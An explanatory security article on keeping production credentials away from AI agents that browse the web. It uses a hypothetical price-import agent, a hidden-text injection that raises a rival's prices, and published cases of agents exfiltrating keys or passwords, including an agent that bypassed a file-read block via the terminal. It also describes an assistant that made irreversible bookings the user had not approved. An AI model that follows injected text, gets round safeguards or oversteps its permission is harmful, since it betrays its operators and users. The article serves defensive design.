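# Keeping production credentials away from AI agents that read the open web

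## Agents, identities and the problem of untrusted web pages

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as fetching a web page or calling an API (an interface for making requests to another program), and receives their results. Organisations use agents for jobs such as looking something up on the open web and then changing a record in their own systems. This is risky because strangers write web pages, and a language model cannot reliably tell their text from the instructions of the people who run it. If the program around the model also holds the password to the company database, anyone who can edit one of those pages has a chance to influence what happens in the database. One remedy is to split the agent into two processes (running programs, each under a particular operating system account). The browsing process reads the web and holds no important passwords,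 while the production process works on the database and never reads the web.

A hypothetical trading company buys from 40 suppliers, each of which publishes its prices on a public page with a different layout. Every night, an agent reads all 40 pages and updates the table the company uses to quote prices to its own customers. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) lists this kind of work, extracting product data from shop listings, among the normal uses of web agents.

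### How an agent works

A language model only takes in a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and produces a likely continuation. It cannot open a network connection or write to a disk, so an ordinary program around it has to do those things. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement as a model that calls tools repeatedly in a loop, where a tool is any function the program offers the model.

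The price agent's program assembles a text called the context, which contains the developer's instructions ("read each supplier's page and record the current prices") and a description of each tool, and sends it to the model. The model returns a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the fetching tool and gives the address of the first supplier's page. The program fetches the page, appends its text to the context and sends the whole context back to the model. The model then returns a call to the database tool with a product code and a price. The program carries out that call and appends the database's reply to the context. The loop continues until the model returns text with no tool call in it.

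The model only writes text, and the program acts on that text using its own account and passwords. Whatever the tools return enters the same context as the developer's instructions, where it can influence every later choice.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Developers think of the context as having two parts, a trusted prompt and untrusted data. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives the example of a recruitment tool, where the prompt asks for a summary of a job candidate's strengths and weaknesses and the data is the candidate's CV. A candidate can put an instruction in the data by adding a line to the CV that tells the model to ignore its instructions and call him the best fit. The model receives both parts as one run of tokens, so whether it follows the added line depends on the model.

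Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL into a web form, and a careless program pastes it into its own command. The cure is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command and the user's text separately and the database never interprets the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that no such cure exists for language models, because a model only predicts the next token and has no separate slot for data.

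Developers can mark where the data begins and ends, train the model to give the developer's instructions priority, or run a detector over incoming text. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one, and he thinks developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection. A later kind of model could prove this forecast wrong. Better training does not obviously remove a second difficulty, however. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a useful agent has to take some direction from what it reads. For example, it learns how to use a tool from the tool's documentation, and if it is asked to summarise a bug report that depends on another, it may sensibly decide to read both. Such direction differs from an attack in its source and in how far it changes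 the task, and current agents have poor information about the source.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text placed in content a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) traces the term, which dates from 2022, to an analogy with SQL injection. Many writers distinguish direct injection, where the user types the hostile text, from indirect injection, where the system reads it in a web page, email or file. Only indirect injection matters for the price agent, because its users are the company's own staff. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) defines indirect injection as instructions in outside content influencing an agent that their source has no legitimate authority to direct. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, 2023) was an early demonstration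 against real products, including Microsoft's Bing chat, and showed that retrieved text could control whether and how an application called other APIs.

To measure how common prompt injection is on the open web, Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for nearly 4,000 known phrasings such as "ignore previous instructions", and then checked the matches. They confirmed injections on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or roughly eight in a million. Most were meant to spoil the output of scrapers or forbid reuse of the page, but 157 injections in their wider collection contained commands, including SQL commands to delete database tables. They also tested injections on 13 models. Smaller models complied in up to 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text, and compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the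 page kept its structure.

These figures are low, and they probably understate the risk to a particular company. A search for known phrases misses injections that are worded differently. The trials used a summarising task, and most of the injections were crude templates not tuned to a particular agent. The frequency of injections across the whole web also doesn't measure the risk to an agent that reads the same 40 pages every night. That risk depends on whether anyone who can edit those pages has a motive to plant an injection, as suppliers who compete on price do.

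A person checking the pages by eye may not notice the injections. About 70% of them were in parts that a browser never displays, such as comments, metadata and the technical headers sent with a page. Many of the rest were hidden by styling, most often by making the text nearly the same colour as its background. A tool that converts the page to plain text removes the styling, so the hidden text looks like the rest.

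### Credentials, identities and production systems

The effect of an injection depends on what the program around the model is allowed to do. A production system is a live system whose data or behaviour matters to the organisation or its customers, such as the one that holds the price table, as opposed to a scratch copy on a developer's laptop. A credential is anything that proves a right to act. An identity is the account a process acts under, together with that account's permissions. The closest term to identity in the glossary of Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) is "principal", the entity that receives authorisations and is therefore the unit of accountability. The same glossary distinguishes authenticating (verifying who makes a request) from authorising (granting access). Neither step involves checking the reason for a request, so a database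 that receives a valid password and a permitted order carries the order out.

An agent can often reach credentials in more places than its developers remember. Many programs receive credentials as environment variables, which are named values that the operating system gives a process when it starts. Any program that the process launches normally inherits copies of them, so an agent that can run shell commands can usually print them all.

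Credentials are also often stored in files. A configuration file may contain the database password, and cloud providers' command-line tools often save keys in the user's home directory, alongside the private keys the user needs to log in to other machines. A process running under the same account can generally read them all.

When someone logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a session cookie, which the browser attaches to later requests to that site. An agent that controls the browser therefore acts as the logged-in user without seeing a password. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to post a comment on one issue in GitLab, a site where developers keep code and track bugs. The task needs access only to that issue and its comment box, but the browser session typically covers everything the user can do on the site.

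Cloud roles are the easiest to overlook because no credentials need to be stored on the disk. An operator can attach a role, meaning a set of rights, to a virtual machine. Any process on that machine can then request temporary keys from a local network address, even if it doesn't need access to the cloud account, unless the operator blocks the route. An agent may therefore still be able to read the company's storage after a developer has removed every password from its files and environment.

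### The naive price agent

In the simplest version of the supplier job, a single process starts at night on a company server with two tools, one that fetches a web page and one that runs an SQL statement on the production database. The database password is stored in an environment variable. To save trouble, the developer has reused the web shop's account, which can write prices and also read orders and customer records.

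Suppose a supplier's web page looks like an ordinary table of bolt sizes and prices in a browser. The page also has a notice to price importers below the table, in white text on a white background. According to the notice, a currency error has made the stored prices for a certain rival's bolts too low, and importers should raise them by 30% before recording the new list. The supplier may have written the notice, or someone who broke into its site may have.

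The agent fetches the page, and the program strips it to text and adds the text, including the notice, to the model's context. The context now contains both an instruction to keep prices correct and a plausible remark about how to do so. If the model treats the remark as part of its task, it next outputs an SQL statement that raises the rival's prices. The program runs the statement under the shop's account, and the database accepts it because the password is correct and the account is allowed to change prices. The model then records the bolt supplier's real prices and moves on to the next page. The next morning, the rival looks expensive, and the log shows a run that finished normally.

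A good model might ignore the notice on most nights, but the page stays up and the agent keeps coming back. If each visit had an independent 1% chance of compliance, the agent would have about a 97% chance of complying at least once in a year of nightly runs; at 0.2%, the chance would be about 52%. These figures only illustrate how repetition can compound a small risk, because visits are not really independent. The same model given the same page will tend to respond in the same way. David C suggests judging such a design by its worst case, the harm an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Here that access includes the customer records.

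### Least privilege

Computer security had principles for this kind of problem long before language models. In *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, the first part of their 1975 paper, Saltzer and Schroeder state that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. They add that this leaves fewer programs to audit when someone has misused a privilege and gives a rationale for where to put the "firewalls" inside a system.

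The principle rules out the borrowed shop account for the price agent. An account that can write to the price table and access nothing else would be enough, and it would keep the customer records out of reach. The company can set these permissions in advance because the job is the same every night. A general-purpose assistant is harder to confine, as Christodorescu and colleagues observe, because nobody knows what rights it needs until the user states the task.

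The narrower account still doesn't prevent the bolt supplier's trick. The job requires both reading the web and changing prices, so a single program that does the whole job legitimately needs both permissions. Least privilege starts to help against the trick only when someone splits the job into smaller programs.

### The confused deputy

Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, was installed in a directory called SYSX. Users could run it and name a file to receive debugging output. To let the compiler store statistics on which language features people used, the staff gave it permission to write files in SYSX, which also held the company's billing records. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for debugging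 output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy argues that the fault arose because the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and the licence on its home directory, and could not specify which to use for a given file. Checking file names would not have fixed this, because SYSX held other sensitive files and some users had legitimate reasons to write there. He preferred to use capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that each identify an object and authorise the holder to use it. A user would give the compiler a ticket for his own output file, but would have no ticket for the billing file to give it.

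The naive price agent is a deputy of this kind. Its authority comes from the company, through the database password, but a web page can determine what it changes. The page's author has even less standing than Hardy's user, who was at least entitled to run the compiler. Tymshare's first repair was a system call that let a program specify which of its two authorities it was using. That repair would not carry over well to an agent, because the model would specify the authority after reading the hostile page. David C similarly concludes that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, but that a language model is "inherently confusable", so they should limit the damage its confusion can cause.

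### Privilege separation

*Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) shows how to divide a program so that attackers have little access to the part that holds most of its rights. Its example is OpenSSH, which lets people log in to a computer over a network. The OpenSSH server had to accept data from anyone on the internet who connected, and the process that handled this data ran as superuser, the Unix account that may do anything. It needed that power for only a few operations, such as checking passwords and signing with the machine's secret key. A bug anywhere in the code that handled network data could therefore give an attacker control of the whole machine.

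In the new design a privileged process, the monitor, starts an unprivileged child for each connection. Before accepting data from the network, the child switches to an otherwise unused account and confines itself to an empty directory in which it cannot create files. When it needs a privileged operation, it sends the monitor a request. The monitor keeps a short list of valid requests, which changes with the stage of the login. At the start the child can request only a signature and some public numbers for the key exchange. Requests to check a password become valid once the user has given a name. An invalid request makes the monitor shut down. The child never receives the secret key, because it sends the monitor the value that needs a signature and gets back only the signature.

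After a successful login, the monitor starts a new child process with only that user's rights. With this design, about two thirds of the code, including outside libraries, ran without special privilege. The change altered some 950 of 44,000 existing lines and added about 3,000, with no significant slowdown in tests. A review of serious holes already known in OpenSSH and in a compression library it used found that the split would have kept each of them from yielding superuser rights, including some that were unknown when the split was built. Slashdot's *OpenSSH Gets Even More Suspicious* (June 2002) reported that version 3.3 turned the feature on by default.

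The starting assumption is mostly what carries over to agents. Provos and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the child completely and ask what she can do next, rather than how likely the child is to resist attack. This assumption suits a process whose model reads strangers' text, perhaps better than it suited OpenSSH, where a programmer could at least fix each bug for good. In the price example, the child corresponds to a browsing process that reads the 40 pages, and the monitor to a production process that holds the database password and accepts only a narrow kind of request.

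Provos and colleagues concede that their OpenSSH design does not stop a compromised child process from opening its own network connections and abusing other systems that trust the machine's address. They treated this as a side issue and left it to separate tools. A browsing process, however, needs network connections to do its job, so taking away its passwords is not enough if the production database, or the local address that issues cloud keys, accepts requests from any process that can reach it.

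## Why one process should not hold both web access and production rights

The price agent should be split so that the identity that reads the web has no rights that matter to the company. Any web page may carry instructions aimed at the model that reads it, and no current model reliably ignores them. An attacker who controls what the model writes can make the process around it do anything that process's identity permits.

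Some developers doubt each of these claims. They may trust the pages because they know who runs them, expect the next model to be immune, or believe that limits on the agent's tools will contain an attack.

### Any page may carry instructions

The price agent reads only 40 pages, all published by firms the company already buys from. This lowers the risk of an injection, because a supplier caught planting one would lose a customer. But people outside the supplier can also put text on its site. A page may include customer reviews, advertisements or a product feed from another firm, and anyone who breaks into the site can change all of it. Checking the pages in advance doesn't help much, because a page can change after it is checked.

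An agent cannot know that a page is harmless before reading it, even if nearly all pages are, as the low count by Khodayari and colleagues suggests. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six security agencies from five countries, lists web search among the routes by which indirect injections reach an agent.

Some evidence suggests that hostile pages are becoming more common. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* describes an April 2026 study in which Google searched Common Crawl and found injections ranging from pranks to attempts at data theft. Google reported that malicious attempts rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The rise was from a small base, so the number is still small, and it counts attempts rather than successful attacks. According to the same article, the best-known attacks are researchers'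 demonstrations, and no company has yet suffered a widely known disaster. The company should therefore plan for the agent to encounter a hostile page at some point, without expecting one on any particular night.

### Models do not reliably ignore them

Security engineers usually judge a defence by how well it withstands an attacker who knows how it works and adapts to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers had stopped doing this for language models. Most tested their defences against a fixed list of old attacks, or against automated attacks not adapted to the defence.

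Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, using methods tuned to each. Ten of the defences concern prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly concern jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output from the model.

In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly writes a hostile text, tries it on the defended model, scores how close the result came to the attacker's goal and uses the score to write a better text. In one version, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a second language model to write the attacks. In another, a genetic algorithm kept the more successful texts and a language model suggested variations on them. The researchers also held an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand.

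The table gives the results of the automated attacks on the ten injection defences. Each percentage is an attack success rate, the share of attacked runs in which the attacker achieved their goal.

| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Special markers set trusted text apart from the rest | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | The program repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
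| StruQ | Developers train the model on examples of attacks | Success in every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Developers train the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector flags suspicious text | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | A separate detector flags suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | A model must repeat a secret key after reading the text; failure suggests an injection | Success in every case tested |
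| MELON | A second run with a harmless task exposes tool calls that the untrusted text caused | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

Several of these defences had looked strong against old attacks. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks with attacks built in, attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2%. A low success rate on a fixed set of attacks is therefore poor evidence that a defence will stop someone trying to beat it.

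People did better than the programs. When the researchers compared the two directly on a selection of scenarios, the genetic algorithm succeeded in 69% of them and the human competitors collectively succeeded in all of them. The competitors found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

Many of the texts that got past the detectors did not look hostile. One was worded as a routine company policy requiring an extra step whenever someone moved a meeting. The bolt supplier's notice about a currency error looks just as routine. A detector strict enough to flag it would probably also flag many honest notices about discounts and delivery charges.

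Nasr and colleagues favoured the attackers by allowing them large amounts of computing power and, in the detector tests, letting the attacking program see the detector's confidence score. They warn that the figures are not comparable across defences, because the benchmarks differ. Some of the models involved, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama-3.3-70B, now have successors. The experiments show that a determined attacker could break each defence, but not how often an ordinary hostile page would take over a model on sale in late 2026. Nasr and colleagues also think detectors are worth having because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. A company can reasonably run one in front of the price agent as long as the safety of the price table doesn't depend on it.

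### Whether better models would be enough

Models may be getting harder to hijack, and the crude injections that Khodayari and colleagues tested rarely worked. Suppose developers cut the success rate of serious attacks to 1%. A clerk who copied prices by hand would also make mistakes and could fall for a false notice, so one could ask why the agent should be held to a higher standard.

One reason is that small risks compound, as they did over the price agent's year of nightly runs. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1% success rate and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep the chance of any success below 1%, the success rate per attempt would have to be about one in 10,000 for 100 attempts, or about one in 36,000 for a hostile page that the agent reads every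 night for a year. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) similarly criticizes products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, calling that rate a failing grade in web security.

An agent also differs from a clerk in how it fails. A clerk's typing errors are mostly small and fall on random products in both directions, whereas a successful injection lets the attacker choose which price to change and by how much. With the naive agent's database password, the attacker could also empty the table.

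The 63% figure assumes that attempts are independent, but repeated attacks are not, and neither are the nightly visits. If a model always reacted to a given text in the same way, a 1% success rate would mean that one text in 100 always works and the rest never do. An attacker who repeated a single text 100 times would then still have only a 1% chance of success. Real models' output is somewhat random, so the chance for a repeated text is between 1% and 63%.

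But an attacker who finds out which attempts failed can change the wording, so later attempts are more likely to work than earlier ones. The bolt supplier can easily find out by asking the company for a quotation on its rival's bolts the next morning. It can also rehearse in private if it guesses which model the company uses. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so failed tool calls in the agent's log may be an early warning. The log can help detect attempts against the live agent, but it won't show rehearsals on the attacker's own computer.

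Failures are also likely to be correlated between companies. A text that takes over one agent will often work on other agents built around the same model, so companies using that model may all be safe for months and then become vulnerable in the same week.

Better models are worth having, since every reduction in the success rate of attacks makes an incident rarer or harder for the attacker to cause. But they don't reduce the damage from a successful attack, which depends on what the process can reach.

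### A hijacked process can use its identity's rights

A hijacked process can do everything its identity permits only in the worst case, because it carries out only the calls that its program makes available to the model. If the price agent's only database tool changed one price by at most 5%, a hijacked model could not use that tool to read customer records, even under the web shop's account. The naive agent has no such limit, because its tool runs any SQL statement. An agent that can run shell commands or control a browser is similarly hard to confine, because these tools allow so many different actions.

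PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes a case in which a limit on one tool failed. Antigravity is Google's code editor, in which agents built on the Gemini model write software. In the demonstration, a developer asked the agent to connect an application to an Oracle accounting product and gave it the address of an online guide, which contained an injection in print too small to notice. The agent had access to the developer's source code, a credentials file, a terminal and a browser. It collected pieces of the code and keys to the developer's Amazon cloud account, and sent them to an address the attacker could monitor.

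Antigravity's default settings prevented the agent's file-reading tool from opening the credentials file, but the agent opened it through the terminal. The block applied only to the file-reading tool, and the agent was running under the developer's account, which had the right to read the file. If the agent had run under an account without that right, the operating system would have blocked the terminal from reading it too. The list of sites the browser could visit also failed, because Google's default list included a public service on which anyone can record incoming requests.

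A person watching might have stopped the agent, but the recommended settings let the model decide when to ask for approval, and the product encourages developers to run several agents in the background. Google warns new users about the risk of data theft. PromptArmor took this to mean that Google already knew of the problem, and published its findings without first reporting them privately.

Agents that work inside a person's own browser hold a different set of rights, because they can click and type on sites where the user has already signed in. That access is much of their appeal, but it also makes a hijacking more damaging. In June 2026 LayerX, a browser security company, published an attack called BioShocking, in which a web page persuades the agent that it is playing a game. The Hacker News' *New BioShocking Attack Tricks AI Browsers Into Leaking User Credentials* (2026) reports that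 LayerX tried it on six AI browsers and assistants, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's Claude browser extension. All six copied a user's credentials and sent them to the attacker.

eSecurity Planet's *BioShocking AI* reports a mixed response from vendors. LayerX disclosed the problem on 30 October 2025 and later listed Atlas as fixed. Such a fix may stop this particular trick, but an agent that keeps the user's sessions still exposes them to the next trick.

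In March, Zenity (2026), another security company, announced PleaseFix, a family of vulnerabilities in Comet and other browsers with built-in agents. Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* (2026) describes two routes into Comet, both starting from an indirect injection in content that the agent processed during routine work. One required no click from the user. The agents could reach the user's local files and signed-in sessions, and Zenity's demonstrations of credential theft included the password manager 1Password. A password manager holds the passwords to a person's other accounts, so an agent with access to one has far more rights than its task suggests.

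LayerX, Zenity and PromptArmor all sell security products, so they have a commercial interest in alarming results. Their demonstrations are good evidence of what a hijacked agent can reach, because a single success is enough to show it, but weak evidence of how often an attack would succeed, since measuring that would take repeated trials.

These products are only loosely similar to the price agent. A coding agent needs the source code to do its work, and a browser assistant is useful largely because it can act as its user, so it is hard to take those rights away without spoiling the product. The price agent, however, needs no password to read a public price page, so the company can remove the production rights from the part that reads the web and lose very little.

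### Two rules about dangerous combinations

Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", calls one dangerous combination the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, fetch the data and send it out, but removing any one of them prevents the theft.

External communication is the easiest part of the trifecta to overlook. Willison notes that any tool that makes a web request can send stolen data out, even if it only loads an image, and that a link the user clicks can do the same. He lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found such attacks, and writes that the vendors usually responded by blocking the route the data took out. Users who combine tools from different sources have no vendor to do this for them, and they can assemble the whole trifecta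 without noticing because each tool looks harmless by itself.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea and on a similar rule from Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser. Meta's rule is that an agent should have no more than two of the following properties within a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can have access to sensitive systems or private data;
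- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something that lasts, such as a database record. If a task needs all three properties and the agent cannot restart with a fresh context, Meta says the agent should not run autonomously and that its actions need human approval or another reliable form of validation. Meta presents the rule as an interim measure until researchers find a way to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

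Both rules reject the naive price agent, which reads strangers' pages, can open customer records through its borrowed account, and can send those records to any address with its fetching tool. The rules give different results once the company gives the agent a narrower account that can reach only the price table. The company quotes those prices to customers every day, so they are hardly private. Without access to private data, the trifecta is incomplete and the agent passes Willison's test. But the narrower account does not stop the bolt supplier, which wants a false number in the table and needs no outgoing message to get it there.

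Meta's rule does cover this case. The price table belongs to a sensitive system even though its contents are not secret, and writing to it changes state. The agent therefore has all three properties and should not run unsupervised. Willison's rule describes data theft accurately, but it was not designed to be a company's only test for agents with write access.

An AI assistant in Australia caused this kind of damage, although no attacker was involved. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes an August ABC News report about an assistant that a user had asked to arrange gym classes. The assistant booked classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the assistant could not undo it. No data left the system. The harm came entirely from the agent's ability to change other people's records, which an injection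 could also exploit.

Splitting the price agent into a browsing process and a production process satisfies the Rule of Two. The browsing process reads untrusted pages and communicates with the outside, but has no access to a sensitive system. It closely matches Meta's example of a web research assistant, which runs in a restrictive sandbox (a confined environment) with no saved login sessions and little private information. The production process can access and change a sensitive system, but does not read the pages. It satisfies the rule only if the browsing process cannot simply pass the supplier's text to it, since untrusted text is still untrusted after another program copies it.

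Meta also allows an agent to move from one permitted pair to another within a session. For instance, an agent might browse the internet, then lose its ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems. This could work for an agent that ends by showing an employee a report, but not for the price agent, which has to change the table while the supplier's notice is still in its context. Unless somebody checks its actions, the price agent needs to make the change in a new session, without the old context.

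The other way to comply is to keep a single process and have an employee confirm each change before the database accepts it. This might be the cheapest solution for a handful of changes a night, but with several hundred, the employee would probably start approving them without looking. Meta itself gives a user "blindly confirming a warning" as an example of how a compliant design can fail. It is also hard for someone who hasn't seen the supplier's page to spot a raised price that comes with a plausible reason.

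Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege and says that it does not prevent spam, ordinary mistakes by the agent or misinformation in its answers. A hijacked browsing process could therefore still report a false price, so the production process has to treat every price it receives as untrusted.

### Official guidance

Government advice has moved in the same direction, although much of it is more general than the rule proposed here. David C gives the clearest version in an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). He recommends an idea from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The bolt supplier has no right to change the trading company's database, so a model that reads the supplier's page should not have that right either, however well it has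 behaved so far.

David C wants developers to rely mainly on deterministic safeguards, ordinary code that restricts what the system can do regardless of the model's output. He is sceptical of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways, and he warns buyers about any product that claims to stop prompt injection altogether. If the remaining risk is too great for a system, he thinks a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

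Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* lists later NCSC recommendations specifically for agents, including the least access for the shortest time, limits on which actions an agent can take and when, and temporary credentials in place of long-lived ones. A temporary credential gives a thief less time to use it, but it would not prevent the bolt supplier's trick, in which the agent itself uses a valid credential when it is supposed to. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in August the NCSC also urged sandboxing, human oversight and tight access controls for autonomous agents.

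OpenAI, which sells agents, gives its business customers similar advice. Its *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions the agent is authorized to take. Security teams therefore have to verify whom an agent is acting for and keep its tasks within permitted bounds. The naive price agent has no such check between the model's output and the database.

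The joint guidance from the six agencies is stricter than any of this. The agencies advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. In one of their scenarios, which resembles the price agent, a company gives a procurement agent wide access to its financial systems, email and contracts to save trouble, and other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool the agent uses and can alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The logs look legitimate because every action was taken under a trusted identity.

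The agencies also warn that if one agent fully trusts another, a compromise of the trusted agent can spread to the one that trusts it. A company could split its price agent into two processes and still have this problem if the production process carried out every request from the browsing process.

Taken literally, the advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks would rule out the naive price agent, because a wrong entry in the price table costs the company money. It would probably allow the browsing half of the divided version, which only reads public pages and reports what it finds. The agencies also suggest that organisations consider alternatives to agents for repetitive work. The other half of the job, writing 40 suppliers' prices into a table every night, is repetitive, and an ordinary program without a language model can do it.

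## What the browsing process may hold and where it may connect

A simple way to judge a browsing process is to imagine that a supplier has taken it over completely. This should let the supplier do almost nothing it couldn't already do from its own office computer.

This test defines the browsing identity, the account under which the browsing process acts. No production system accepts any credential that the identity holds or can obtain, and no system treats the identity's requests more favourably than a stranger's because of where they come from. Location matters because some internal databases and administration pages answer any machine on the company's network without requiring a password. The word "almost" allows for two exceptions: the process must have its task and be able to call a language model.

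### Contexts, processes and identities

Many agent frameworks let one program run several sub-agents, each with its own prompt and message history. This keeps the text that one sub-agent reads out of the others' contexts, but it doesn't give them different rights. Developers sometimes mistake this for separating the agents themselves.

Suppose the company rewrites the price agent as one program with two sub-agents. One, the reader, fetches the suppliers' pages and can run shell commands, which it needs to convert some suppliers' PDF price lists to text. The other, the writer, has the database tool. The reader does not start out with the database password in its context. But the password is an environment variable of the program, and every shell command the program launches inherits a copy, including those the reader requests. If the bolt supplier's notice gets the reader to list the environment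 variables, the password appears in the reader's context. The reader can then leak it by including it in the address of the next page it fetches.

Removing the shell tool would block this route. But the two sub-agents would still share one memory and one set of rights, so a bug in any of the program's other tools could expose the password again.

Running the sub-agents as separate processes doesn't help much if both run under the same account. On Linux, a process can normally read the environment variables of the same user's other processes through the /proc directory. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), which explains how it runs agents in its automation system, lists /proc among the places where a hijacked agent with a shell can find credentials.

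Giving agents separate accounts may not protect their credentials if they share a machine. AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances* describes an Amazon cloud service in which several agents can run on one virtual machine. Each agent receives credentials for its own cloud role, but any code on the machine can read the credentials of all of them. AWS tells customers that neither containers nor processes form a security boundary there, and that agents with different permissions should not share a session. AWS also notes that file permissions don't restrict access in another of the service's configurations. An agent can set permissions on stored files, but every access check succeeds because the agent is the machine's only user.

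Two processes have separate identities only if neither can obtain the other's credentials. Separate contexts still help keep a stranger's text away from the model that makes decisions, but they don't protect credentials when the processes share an account.

### Building the browsing process

The company can enforce the browsing identity's limits with a sandbox. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) defines sandboxing for agents as running each component with a restricted view of the files, limited network access, controlled environment variables and only explicitly granted credentials.

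For the price agent, the company starts by creating an operating system account just for browsing. The account belongs to no administrative group and has no role in production. If the company uses a cloud provider, it should also put the browsing machine in a separate cloud account, so that a careless permission in the production account is less likely to extend to that machine.

The process then needs to run in a container or a small virtual machine. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a sandbox for coding agents, classifies these tools by where the security boundary lies. A container gives a group of processes its own view of files and network but uses the host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine runs its own kernel. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide for users of the company's coding agent, explains that a flaw in a shared kernel could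 let hostile code escape from a container. To escape from a virtual machine, the code would need a flaw in the software that emulates the machine. gVisor, a tool that lies between the two, handles most of the requests that a container would otherwise send to the host's kernel. Programs that open and close many files can run 10 to 200 times slower under gVisor.

A carefully configured container is probably enough if the host machine holds nothing important. Anthropic's example configuration runs the agent as an ordinary user, removes the special privileges Linux can grant to a process, and makes the main file system read-only. The agent can write only to temporary directories in memory, which are erased when the container stops. If production software runs on the same host, a virtual machine is safer, and a separate host is safer still.

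The company should create the sandbox for one task and destroy it afterwards, because a hijacked process could otherwise leave altered files or browser settings for the next run. It could also use a new sandbox, with a new context, for each supplier. The bolt supplier's notice would then be gone by the time an agent read the rival's page. If the production process also accepted only a supplier's own prices from that supplier's sandbox, the notice could not change the rival's entries. The extra sandboxes would add little time. Anthropic gives a boot time of under 125 milliseconds for Firecracker, a program that runs small virtual machines, so starting 40 machines would add about five seconds a night, plus the time to start a browser in each.

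A process in a container can read the host's files only if the operator mounts them, which makes them available inside the container. Mounting a developer's whole home directory would include the keys stored there. Anthropic warns that even read-only access to a project folder can expose credentials.

GitHub takes a riskier approach to files because its agents need the host's compilers and scripts. It mounts the host's entire file system read-only and covers selected directories with empty ones, which hides credentials only if someone remembers every directory that contains them. The browsing process needs no compilers, so the company can start with an empty file system, install only a browser and the agent program, and add other files if the job needs them.

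The browser also needs an empty profile. A profile is the folder where the browser keeps cookies, saved passwords, history and extensions, so using an employee's profile would bring in that employee's logged-in sessions. The browser can read public price pages without any of that data, but a supplier that shows prices only to registered customers needs a different arrangement.

#### No cloud role

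Any program on the machine can request keys to the machine's cloud role from a local address called the metadata service, even if no credentials are stored on disk. AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that its agent machines use this service in every network mode, so selecting a mode with no internet access doesn't remove the keys.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that in an early version of this AWS service, the metadata service did not require a session token, which a caller must normally request before asking for keys. An attacker might therefore have obtained the keys without running code on the machine, by tricking a program there into fetching a chosen address. AWS has since fixed this, but requiring a token doesn't stop code on the machine that can request one.

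The safest course is to attach no AWS role. *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation*, by BeyondTrust, which sells access-management software, says customers can create AWS's managed browser and its code-running sandbox without a role, which leaves no credentials there to steal. The AWS environments that host the agent program itself require a role, which a company should limit to what the program needs to run, with no access to production data.

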